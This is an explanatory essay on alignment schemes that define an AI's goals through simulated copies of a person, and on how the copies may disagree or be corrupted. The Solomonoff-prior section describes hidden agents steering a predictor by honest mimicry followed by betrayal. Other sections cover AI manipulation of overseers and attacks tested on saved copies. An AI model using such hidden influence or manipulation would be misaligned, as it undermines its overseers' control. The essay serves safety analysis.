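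Dividing a question doesn't always make it simpler. Christiano assumes that half the time, the random method picks a question and then takes one of its sub-questions. If each question has 16 sub-questions, a given sub-question comes up at least 1/32 as often as all the questions that lead to it combined. The sub-question is therefore guaranteed to be simpler than the original question only if the original makes up less than 1/32 of that total, which means a copy who sees the sub-question must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, each division has to discard about five bits of information about the original. For example, a copy asked for the date of an event can't tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

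Christiano estimates how simple a piece must be to be safe from the number of questions people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. With some deliberate searching for attacks, he thinks testers could find out whether a hundred million random questions (about 27 bits) contain one, and he would be surprised if they found one that worked on a careful person. He would feel unsafe relying on 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), so on his measure the limit of safety is somewhere between the two.

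But the group loses any ability that depends on seeing the whole. A translator might read a French sentence and know what it means in English without being able to explain how. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough divisions the group can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough such overseers could still work out how to use expertise from outside the group, but he doesn't know whether they could.

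Moral judgment, like translation, may be hard to break into smaller parts. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* raises this possibility for a person's sense of what it means to be helpful and leave someone else in control. If Ines's concern for animals is similar, none of her copies could follow any argument about pigs, and that would be their only protection against a wicked one.

Some bad arguments might also remain persuasive when divided. Instead of reading an argument, copies could examine a description of how it persuaded Ines. But the description might persuade them too, as might a description of how they evaluated it, and so on. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument would deserve to be called unreasonable. He later concluded that his specific method for dividing messages can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach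 plausible.

### Forecasts that contain other minds

An AI can also get a corrupt answer while Ines stays sane, if the method that identifies or predicts her is faulty. Christiano's 2012 definition and Leake's formula both rely on some version of the universal (Solomonoff) prior. Christiano argued that this prior could give influence to agents with aims of their own, and Mark Xu explains the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

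Suppose the prior is used to predict the next letter that Ines types. Every program that has matched her typing so far gets a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. One program simulates Ines and her room, and it is long because it has to describe her brain. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning. The laws of physics may be short to write down, but the program also needs directions for finding her keyboard. Running it would take an enormous amount of computation, but its weight depends only on its length. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads Ines's next letter from a signal they send.

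That detour could be the shortest route. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python, in which programmers must type each letter of code ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The quickest way to write almost any program is to put it in quotation marks and use the command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so that only the letters of that command have to be repeated. If the imaginary language had some safety feature that Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass it.

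An inhabited universe may have a very short description. Xu considers Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. He estimates that about 16 bytes would be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read one cell at intervals. Allowing for error, he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

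Suppose the inhabitants realize that somebody in another universe may be using the universal prior to make an important decision, and want to influence that decision. They simulate Ines and broadcast her typing through whichever cells a short program is most likely to read. For years they broadcast it accurately, so the program that contains them keeps its vote. When the simulated Ines is about to answer what the future should be like, they broadcast their own answer instead.

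The broadcasters' influence depends on how long the program containing them is compared with the honest one. If it is ten bits shorter, it gets 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times the weight of the honest program, and if it is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth. Christiano's definition uses only the shortest program, so the broadcasters would control everything if theirs were shorter and nothing if it were longer. Leake's formula combines many hypotheses, so they would have some influence either way.

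In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a former sceptic explains why the broadcasters' program might be shorter than an honest one. An honest program has to specify that its data come from a thinking being and not, for example, from inside a star or a cloud of dust. People assume that whoever is making a prediction is a thinking being inside the universe, but this assumption isn't built into the universal prior, so the program needs extra bits for it. The broadcasters' program can leave out most of this information, because the broadcasters care only about places where somebody is making decisions.

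Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and then changes its behaviour need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the inhabitants think of the change themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. Broadcasters with different aims might not cancel each other out, since a program's vote shrinks so quickly with its length that the simplest inhabited universe might outweigh all the others. A hundred equally strong rivals could also take turns, each with a 1 per cent chance of interfering.

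Other objections are harder to answer. The broadcasters have to guess which cells an outside program would read, and one critic argued that intelligence and effort can't help them if they have no idea which ones. *Changing my mind* adds that the broadcasters' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly. They must also care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with their rivals. Their program also loses weight as important moments pass without interference. The former sceptic finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

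The designers could also limit how long programs may run. Leake's formula does a mild version of this by favouring fast programs. A strict limit would exclude most inhabited universes, but a commenter pointed out that it would probably exclude ours too, since our universe requires an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs would be efficient predictors of some other kind, and one of them might have its own goals. Changing the AI's decision theory may not help either, because the broadcasters' influence would appear to the AI as ordinary beliefs about the world.

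This danger seems remote for today's learned imitations, which don't use the universal prior, but it is more serious for a formal definition that does. Choosing another prior may not be enough to avoid it. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that a more general argument, which depends little on the details of the universal prior, leads to the same worry.

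### Strange surroundings

Ines's surroundings may change her even if nobody wants them to, like the unsuitable air in ARC's example. People already recognize some states in which they shouldn't trust their own judgment. *Legitimate Deliberation* mentions dreaming, exhaustion and drunkenness, and notes that a contract signed while drunk may be unenforceable. Those states wear off, and the person can then reconsider her decisions. A badly designed simulation might keep Ines in a mild version of one of them for as long as it ran, so she would never get to reconsider with a clear head.

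An emulation of a brain also has no body unless the designers supply one. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone from the empty stomach that makes people want food. The designers could imitate its rise and fall, hold it constant or leave it out, and each choice would give Ines slightly different wants. Nobody knows whether a woman who had not been hungry, cold or in pain for a hundred years would still give those experiences their proper weight when deciding how animals should be treated in the future.

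Ines's companions and the length of her reflection raise similar problems. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has pointed out that people's preferences are specific to the society they live in. If Ines spends centuries among a few colleagues, with no children, strangers or elections, she may lose preferences that only make sense in a society like ours. If the colleagues are copies of her, they will also be slow to notice what she overlooks. And if she never ages and has no deadline, she may stop understanding why other people can't wait.

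Knowing that she is simulated could also corrupt Ines's reflection. *Changing my mind* compares the argument about broadcasters to an argument for God, in which a conscious being reasons that another conscious being probably created it, takes a personal interest in it, and may punish it for disobedience. This argument is weak for most people, but Ines does have creators who made her for a purpose. She might try to please them instead of working out what she wants. She might also bargain with simulators she has only imagined, which would expose her to the kind of blackmail that worried critics of Christiano's 2012 definition.

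Wei Dai has nevertheless suggested using simulated people to protect real ones. He imagines emulations living with companions in a familiar and supportive virtual place, beyond the reach of powerful manipulators. The AI's final goal would refer to the emulations' conclusions, but the AI would learn from real people until it could work out what those conclusions were. If somebody corrupted the real people in the meantime, the AI might eventually become capable enough to stop relying on them. Christiano added that the emulations would not have to stay sheltered, because they could choose any experience they thought would improve their views.

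Another participant replied that such people have the same weaknesses as everyone else and are safer only because of where they live. Inaccurate emulations may even be worse judges than the originals. Christiano's point also depends on how well the emulated people choose their experiences. By the time Ines decides which experiences would improve her views, her surroundings will already have influenced that decision.

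### Can her own HCH define manipulation?

A definition of manipulation would help with several of these problems, because designers could then forbid it. An idea that its proposer called half-baked uses HCH, the tree of copies who consult one another, as the standard. Let *a* be something the AI does, *x* the information it conveys by doing so, and *q* any question from a chosen range. The AI's action influences Ines only through the information if

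HCH(*q*), given that the AI does *a*, ≈ HCH(*x*, *q*), given that the AI does nothing.

Suppose the AI shows Ines a harrowing film that contains some statistics about pigs. We compare what her HCH would say about farming after she has seen the film with what it would have said if she had not seen the film but the statistics had come with the question. If the answers differ, the film did more than inform her. The proposer preferred HCH to a simulation of Ines's next hour because HCH might also reveal changes in what she would want in the long run.

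Much depends on the choice of *x*. If it can be any text, the AI could threaten Ines with a gun and defend itself by pointing to an argument that would have had the same effect. The AI might also manipulate her severely for a year and then restore her original answers. Even a small change in her answers could have enormous consequences when somebody acts on them.

The proposer conceded that *x* itself might be manipulative. The definition therefore reduces all manipulation to manipulation through text given to HCH. This is useful if the text is a short list of facts that couldn't mislead anyone. If the text is a long moral argument, we need to know whether HCH can read it without being corrupted, and we can't use the definition to decide that without already assuming a notion of corruption. So the proposal is circular when HCH is itself the reflector that needs protection, though not when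 it uses a trustworthy HCH to protect a real person from an AI.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* considers several other definitions. One would penalize the AI for any change in what a person wants, but that would also discourage it from teaching her the history of philosophy. Another would require the AI not to care what she ends up believing, yet a good teacher has to care whether a student has understood. A third would count influence as manipulation if it moved her away from what she would conclude with infinite time in good conditions. This may suit an ordinary assistant, but it doesn't help with a reflector, because the reflector's long reflection is itself in doubt. The post concludes that the ordinary distinction between advice and manipulation depends on an incoherent idea of free will and may have no precise version that designers could use.

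*Legitimate Deliberation* is more hopeful. It proposes that AI systems and people keep improving their understanding of what makes reasoning trustworthy, such as valid logic, fair treatment of rival hypotheses and the absence of a motive to reach a particular conclusion. An AI shouldn't simply maximize people's approval of its reasoning, because the reasoning they approved of most would probably exploit some flaw in their judgment. The hope is that a roughly correct understanding can correct its own mistakes. But the post acknowledges that the result can easily be catastrophic if designers rule out many forms of manipulation and miss a few. A commenter added that people's ideas of legitimate reasoning also conflict, so even careful improvement from slightly different starting points could lead to different results.

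### The same weakness in every copy

Christiano describes two ways copies of him might fail. One day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed, and the other copies could probably stop him. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, the same argument would persuade ten copies if they all saw it.

Suppose a bad argument has a 1 in 10 chance of fooling any one person, and eleven different people hear it and vote. If they react independently, the chance that it fools a majority is about 3 in 10,000. If the voters are eleven copies of Ines in the same state, the chance stays close to 1 in 10, because the main uncertainty is whether the argument works on Ines. If it does, the vote will probably be nearly unanimous, and the designers may take this as evidence that her conclusion is stable.

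A saved state also gives attackers something to practise on. Anyone who steals it, or can predict it well enough, could try a million arguments on fresh copies and deliver only the one that worked. The designers could test for weaknesses first in the same way. But to fix a weakness they would have to warn or alter Ines, and then test the changed version from the beginning.

Choosing different people would help, though probably less than the calculation suggests. Adversarial images that fool one neural network often fool networks of other designs, so combining several networks gives little protection. People are also alike in many ways, and the same flattering or frightening idea may work on many of them. Corrupting a varied group is still harder than corrupting copies of Ines, because the attacker has to find something that works on most of the members instead of just on her.

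## What each scheme does when copies of one person disagree

Copies of one person can reach opposite conclusions even if nobody corrupts them. Suppose Ines is careful, kind to animals and fond of forests. A laboratory starts two copies of her, called Ruth and Flora, and lets each reflect for a subjective century. Ruth ends up caring only about reducing suffering. She wants the galaxies within reach to stay lifeless, because any large population of living things will include some in pain. Flora comes to value variety of life above everything else, and wants wild worlds everywhere, each with its own forests, predators and parasites. Both can explain every step of their reasoning, and each thinks the other went wrong.

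A third future is neither copy's favourite. Engineers could fill the galaxies with gardens of many species and design them so that almost nothing feels pain. These invented ratings show how much each copy likes each future:

| Future | Ruth | Flora |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeless galaxies | 100 | 0 |
| Painless gardens | 80 | 70 |
| Wild worlds | 0 | 100 |

### The schemes side by side

What happens next depends on how a scheme uses its copies:

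| Scheme | Side by side or in succession | How long each copy lives | What passes between copies | What could reveal divergence | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed human (2012) | One run | As long as she likes | Nothing, unless she copies herself | Nothing outside the run | The person at the end of the run |
| HCH | Side by side, in a tree | About a day | Questions and answers | Conflicting reports to one copy | The copy at the top |
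| Chain of delegates | In succession | A day as delegate, within a continuing life | Memories and the choice of successor | Comparison with other versions she could have become | The last delegate |
| QACI | Mostly in succession | About a week | A file | Parallel branches of the chain | The last copy, averaged over hypotheses |
| Emulated researchers | Side by side | Indefinitely | Conversation and shared records | Comparison with each other and with the original | Not specified |
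| Reset copies | Both | Hours or days | Notes or an updated saved state | Tests against the saved state | The saved state or its reviewer |
| Learned imitations | Side by side, as separate runs | One conversation | Nothing, or a summary | Repeated runs and the living person | Whoever interprets the runs |

Only the chain of delegates and QACI have a method for combining different verdicts, and neither was designed for a case like Ruth and Flora. Christiano and his colleagues let the chain carry a probability distribution over delegates but left open how to weigh delegates who want different things. QACI averages over hypotheses about where in the universe the question file is.

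The other schemes had no obvious need for a rule for disagreements, because each relies on one verdict, tries to stop copies from diverging, leaves emulations to govern themselves, or wasn't meant to settle anyone's values.

HCH can even hide a disagreement. In its defining equation, an answer depends only on the question and the machine, so two copies who receive the same question always agree. Repeating the question therefore can't reveal the disagreement. Somebody would have to vary the wording or order of the questions to discover that Ines could have become either Ruth or Flora.

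### What each would do with Ruth and Flora

The 2012 definition contains only one century, and a trivial detail, such as how the terminal displays its first message, might decide whether that century is Ruth's or Flora's. The specified goal then favours either lifeless galaxies or wild worlds. An AI that can't tell whose century it is, and thinks the two equally likely, would plant gardens instead, because gardens have an expected rating of (80 + 70) ÷ 2 = 75 and the other futures have 50 each. This compromise lasts only while the AI is uncertain. If it later works out that the century was Ruth's, it has reason to destroy the gardens.

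In HCH, each copy works for only a day, so a century of thought would take about 36,500 copies. One branch of the tree might return a report that Ruth could have written, while another returns one that Flora could have written. The copy at the top has the rest of her day to choose between them. She still likes both animals and forests, so she may well prefer gardens if one of the reports mentions them.

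In the chain of delegates, Ines chooses only between possible tomorrows, never between Ruth and Flora. She might take a step towards Ruth because tomorrow's Ines will have visited a slaughterhouse. If the distribution ends up evenly divided, the AI needs the weighting that Christiano and colleagues didn't supply. If 999 of every 1,000 acceptable centuries lead to Ruth, their defence against manipulation could settle the matter by treating Flora as a suspicious exception, even if she noticed something that the others missed.

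A century in QACI takes about 5,200 weekly replays, and the last copy writes the scoring function. Suppose hypotheses with 60 per cent of the weight lead to Ruth's scores and the rest lead to Flora's. Commands that lead to lifeless galaxies then average 60, those that lead to wild worlds average 40, and those that lead to gardens have the highest average, 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76. But the weights depend on how simple each hypothesis is, not on how well either copy reasoned. The last copy would probably also be milder than Ruth or Flora, because she has only read about the century.

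Emulated researchers would not produce a single output. Ruth and Flora would both be alive, with colleagues and perhaps votes, and the result would depend on whatever government the emulations had set up. If Flora ran faster or had made more copies of herself, she might get her way.

Shulman's resets avoid the disagreement by giving up most of the reflection, so neither of the disagreeing copies would come into existence. With a reset every ten days, a century would consist of about 3,650 fresh starts, and the verdict would come from a woman who likes animals and forests and has not yet had to choose between them.

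A digital twin might become Ruth in some runs and Flora in others. An operator who uses a single run picks between them by chance. One who uses the most common ending could discard 49 runs out of 100 because the other 51 agree. If the model always chooses its most likely next word, every run ends the same way, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. Counting runs also assumes that the model reaches each ending about as often as Ines would. In the simulated societies that Atif and colleagues studied, several combinations of values that were rare at the start became more common, so the count may reflect the model more than Ines.

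### Has anyone made a mistake?

Ruth and Flora may both have made mistakes. Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that moral reflection has no outside test of when to stop. People stop when they no longer want to change their morality, so they judge the finished morality by its own standards and not by the values they began with. Mistakes therefore tend to end reflection too early. Someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom can make the task much easier by dropping one of them, and a dropped value is unlikely to come back. Ines cared about both pain and forests, and each copy may have made her life simpler by dropping one.

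A reader suggested a safeguard, which Armstrong had also considered: resolving an inconsistency should not make a person's morality less complex. Ruth would fail this test immediately. But another reader pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for different races with one rule for everybody also makes a person's morality simpler. A sudden loss of complexity is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

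Whether a copy can be mistaken depends on what facts there are about values. Wei Dai describes six possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* and doesn't claim to know which is right. In two of them, there are facts about what everyone should value, so if copies disagree, at least one has probably missed some of those facts.

He also raised with Wyeth the possibility that only the translation of a person's vague wishes into definite preferences can be correct or incorrect. If so, at least one copy has probably translated Ines's feelings badly. Even unanimous copies could be wrong, because they might all make the same mistake.

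Alternatively, there may be no correct translation, but each person's reflection still converges on one answer. In that case, Ruth and Flora need more time, or something has interfered with one of them. In Wei Dai's fifth possibility, reflection doesn't converge even for one person, and the result may depend on whether she drank coffee beforehand or which argument she heard first. Neither copy is then mistaken. Ines had no values for a simulation to discover, though Ruth and Flora may each have real values now. In the sixth, there are no facts even about what is rational, so the laboratory can't appeal to rationality to choose between the copies.

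More time is the right remedy if each person's reflection converges, but it is useless if Ines's reflection diverges. A laboratory that sees only Ruth and Flora can't tell which of these is true.

Wei Dai places Yudkowsky closest to the view that a correct translation exists, or perhaps to the view that each person converges. This fits Yudkowsky's hope that better information and thinking will remove many disagreements. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) rejects the assumption behind that hope, that an idealized state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express. If that criticism is right, the laboratory has learned of two people Ines might become, but neither gives a clearer picture of who she already was.

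### Why there may be no single ideal self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in 2021, discussing the view that something is valuable for Ines if, and because, she would value it after some idealizing procedure. Anyone who holds this view has to distinguish good procedures from brainwashing, but can't do so by checking which procedure finds the right values, because on this view the procedure itself makes the values right.

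Choosing the procedure without consulting Ines, for instance by giving her full information, might not resolve the disagreement. Ruth and Flora could read every book in the library in different orders and still disagree, because facts about pain and forests don't determine how much each should count.

A second option is to use whatever procedure Ines favours today, but she may be torn about that too. This option also protects her present opinion about procedures from criticism. If her favourite method told her to stop caring about forests, she might reasonably take that as evidence against the method.

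The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealized Ines would choose. This is circular, because idealizing Ines already requires a procedure, and far too many procedures produce an Ines who would endorse them. Ruth and Flora each approve of the century that produced them. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might also describe the experience as seeing the light.

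Adding more checks doesn't settle the question. Suppose the laboratory accepts a step in the argument only if ten copies of Ines endorse it after a thousand years. It could just as easily require a hundred copies, or a billion years. Carlsmith finds that he can always imagine a more thorough procedure, and each one might expose a mistake in the one before.

Carlsmith also points out that different procedures may agree, and that a concept with a vague boundary can still be useful. Hardly any plausible version of Ines would want to torture cats or spend the galaxies' resources on eating bricks, so the versions can rule out some futures even if they can't agree on one. He suggests treating idealized selves as advisors, with the actual person deciding which of them to trust.

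Christiano, who designed the 2012 definition, HCH and much of the chain of delegates, largely conceded the point in his response to Carlsmith. He still hoped that people could improve their situation in small steps, with the people at each step endorsing the next. But he thought the simplest version of this would quickly lose its value once it had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. He added that different procedures could balance one person's conflicting desires differently.

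### Evidence about convergence

Present agreement is weak evidence of agreement after a century. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason to expect people with different starting points to settle all such questions the same way, unless objective moral facts guide them.

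That argument is about different people. Copies of Ines start with the same intuitions and habits of argument, so they should diverge less than strangers do. We don't know how much less, because we can't have a real person live through the same century twice and compare the results.

In a small experiment, Faiciuc (2025), *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, asked 179 people to judge repeatedly a dilemma in which pushing one person off a bridge saves others. The number of lives saved rose step by step and then fell. Most people gave the same judgment throughout, but 24.6 per cent (about 44 people) either changed their judgment at a threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their switching point depended on whether the number was rising or falling. Only hysteresis is evidence that the path matters, so the path probably affects fewer than a quarter of people. However, the experiment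 used one dilemma, whereas a century would contain many thousands of judgments, each of which could affect the next.

The language models that rewrote their own instructions offer a rough comparison. Stroganov asked five of them directly about their values, without any rewriting, and found that each model's final instructions were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The starting point evidently affects the final instructions, which suggests that Ruth and Flora would still have something in common. The result can't show how much, because there were only three runs in each condition and the measure was based on wording.

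Another part of the experiment bears on Carlsmith's point about self-approval. GPT-5.1 had approved each change between versions when it made it. But in Stroganov's blind tests of consecutive versions, the model, still following its older instructions, preferred the older version's answer in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer version's in three. It had no consistent preference in the other seven.

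Some people have proposed studying human reflection directly, by surveying participants before a retreat on moral questions and checking whether their answers predict their views afterward. This would show how much a person's starting point matters, but it couldn't show what the same person would have concluded after a different retreat.

### Keeping the norms and leaving out the rest

A simulation of the whole person reproduces her moods, vanity and habits along with her reasoning. June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, would instead extract the norms a person uses to decide what to value and work out what follows from them.

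Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The AI looks for a decision procedure that matches the causal structure of Ines's brain, describes her behaviour compactly, and interprets her charitably, as someone who mostly makes sense. It then works out what her thoughts refer to, building up from her sense experiences. The decision procedure includes the standards that Ines applies to her own values. Suppose Flora stopped thinking about pain mainly because a friend found the subject tedious. If Ines's standards reject that as a reason, the AI leaves out the change.

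Ku regards Christiano's approach as extrapolation from garbage input. Simulated people might keep their moral blind spots, go subtly mad in strange surroundings, or gradually become other people, and Ku sees the mechanisms meant to prevent this as ad hoc fixes to a flawed approach. Choosing a better person to simulate doesn't solve the problem, because even history's most virtuous people had glaring moral flaws.

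Wei Dai preferred Christiano's design in one respect, because it relies on fewer assumptions about what morality is. He also doubted that a person's fundamental norms determine much, because people's views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play, and some people want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku replied that the theory excludes such influences and counts only correct reasoning from the norms.

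That reply deals with distortion, but not with the possibility that Ines's norms permit both conclusions. They may require her to weigh pain against variety carefully without specifying the weights. Ku's AI would then still have to choose between Ruth and Flora, even after removing the parts of their disagreement that came from flattery or fatigue.

Another reader objected that a brain alone doesn't determine what its owner wants. A thermostat's spring opens and closes a switch, but nobody can tell the thermostat's target temperature without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that Ines's reasoning about the causes of her experiences makes her thoughts refer to the outside world. Ku also acknowledged that building a particular theory of ethics into an AI could be brittle, and hoped to make the theory self-correcting. Christiano's design depends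 less on getting philosophy right beforehand and more on the simulated person getting it right later.

### Five rules for combining the verdicts

**Act only where the copies agree.** Ruth and Flora agree on less than one might expect. Arbital's example of something nearly everybody would want was preventing a runaway machine from killing everyone, but Ruth might not object if the deaths were painless, because she cares only about suffering. Where the copies disagree, the AI does nothing. That favors Ruth, because most of the universe would then presumably stay lifeless, as she wanted.

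**Let the copies vote.** One Ruth and one Flora would tie. If the laboratory runs a hundred centuries and gets 55 Ruths and 45 Floras, a simple majority chooses lifeless galaxies. Averaging their ratings gives lifeless galaxies 55, wild worlds 45 and gardens 75.5, so the same copies choose gardens. But the averages depend on the scale each copy uses. Suppose Ruth rates lifeless galaxies at 0, gardens at −200 and wild worlds at −1,000. Her preferences haven't changed, because she has only stretched and shifted the scale. With one Ruth and one Flora, the totals are now 0 for lifeless galaxies, −130 for gardens and −900 for wild worlds, so lifeless galaxies win. Arithmetic can't determine how much one copy's strong feelings should count against another's, so somebody has to decide.

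Discussion before the vote may introduce other accidental influences. In a study where language models deliberated on moral questions, GPT revised only 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of its verdicts when the models answered simultaneously, while Claude and Gemini revised 28 to 41 per cent. The format of the discussion had a strong effect, and GPT and Gemini conformed much more than Claude. Copies of Ines would be equally stubborn at the start, but their speaking order could still affect the result.

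**Let them bargain.** Nash bargaining, a standard rule, chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of each side's gains over what she would get if talks failed. Suppose that if talks fail, each copy controls half the galaxies, which both rate at 50. Gardens then score (80 − 50) × (70 − 50) = 600, and no other future or mixture of futures scores higher. But whoever sets this fallback largely determines the bargain. If the fallback is that nobody builds anything, Ruth already has what she wants and has no reason to negotiate. The same is true of Flora if the fallback is that life spreads unmanaged.

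Forethought is fairly hopeful about trade between moral views, because one side may want the Milky Way and another everything else, or both may accept a "hybrid good" that serves both views. The gardens are a hybrid good. Dividing the galaxies works less well here, because Ruth minds suffering wherever it happens, including in Flora's half. Flora could also exploit this concern by threatening to breed creatures in constant pain unless Ruth gave in. Forethought warns that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value on views like Ruth's.

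An AI might try to learn the terms of a fair bargain by watching the copies make smaller bargains. Kosoy pointed out that if cooperating agents always choose efficient plans, an observer can treat the group as maximizing a weighted sum of its members' goals. The AI could infer the weights from how Ruth and Flora run a shared nature reserve and use them to decide what to do with galaxies. But weights that give a fair bargain over a reserve may not give one when the AI has many more options. Christiano also objected that real committees seldom reach efficient compromises, so the AI would still have to work out what the members would have agreed on after more deliberation.

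**Return to the original.** Ines can hear both copies and decide, much as Carlsmith recommends. This keeps the decision with someone who still cares about both pain and forests. But she may be unable to follow the arguments in a short time. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The disagreement can also reappear in Ines's own judgment, because she may choose differently depending on whether she hears Ruth or Flora first. Fresh copies of her could hear the case in different orders, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests for stored judges.

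The AI could **keep the options open** by protecting people, preventing anyone from settling the matter by force, and waiting. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay suggested that people should perhaps decide what kind of *process* they want, since human values have never yet stopped changing. This suits real people, who can go on living while they think. It is harder to apply to Ruth and Flora if each has permanently dropped the value that the other kept, because waiting won't bring them to agree. They also judge the harm of waiting differently, since Ruth counts the animals that suffer in the meantime, while Flora counts the species that die out and the worlds that remain empty.

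### Who chooses the rule?

Ruth would like a rule that requires agreement before anyone creates life. Flora would like one that lets life spread unless both copies object. If most copies turn out like Ruth, she will also favor majority voting. Each can defend her choice sincerely, because after a century of reflection she has opinions about fairness too. Having the copies vote on the rule doesn't settle the dispute, because they would first need a rule for counting that vote.

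*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating people's preferences can move the moral choices elsewhere without eliminating them. The same happens when the preferences come from copies of one person. A designer who averages the ratings has decided how to compare Ruth's feelings with Flora's. A designer who defers to the original has decided that a person's earlier self has authority over her later ones. A designer who uses only one run has also made such a decision, by giving all the authority to whichever copy that run happens to produce.

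The most defensible arrangement is probably for Ines to choose the rule before the scan, when she doesn't know which copy she will become. If she wants to limit how badly either copy would fare, she has good reason to choose a rule that leads to the gardens, which both copies rate at least 70. She might also ask for many centuries instead of two, and ask the AI to delay anything irreversible until it has compared them.

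But Ines may not want to treat all her possible successors equally. She might exclude a version of herself who no longer minds pain, or one who would leave the universe empty. That would rule out some real corruption, but it would also use her values on the day of the scan to judge the reflection that was supposed to examine them. If she were scanned a month later, she might exclude different versions.
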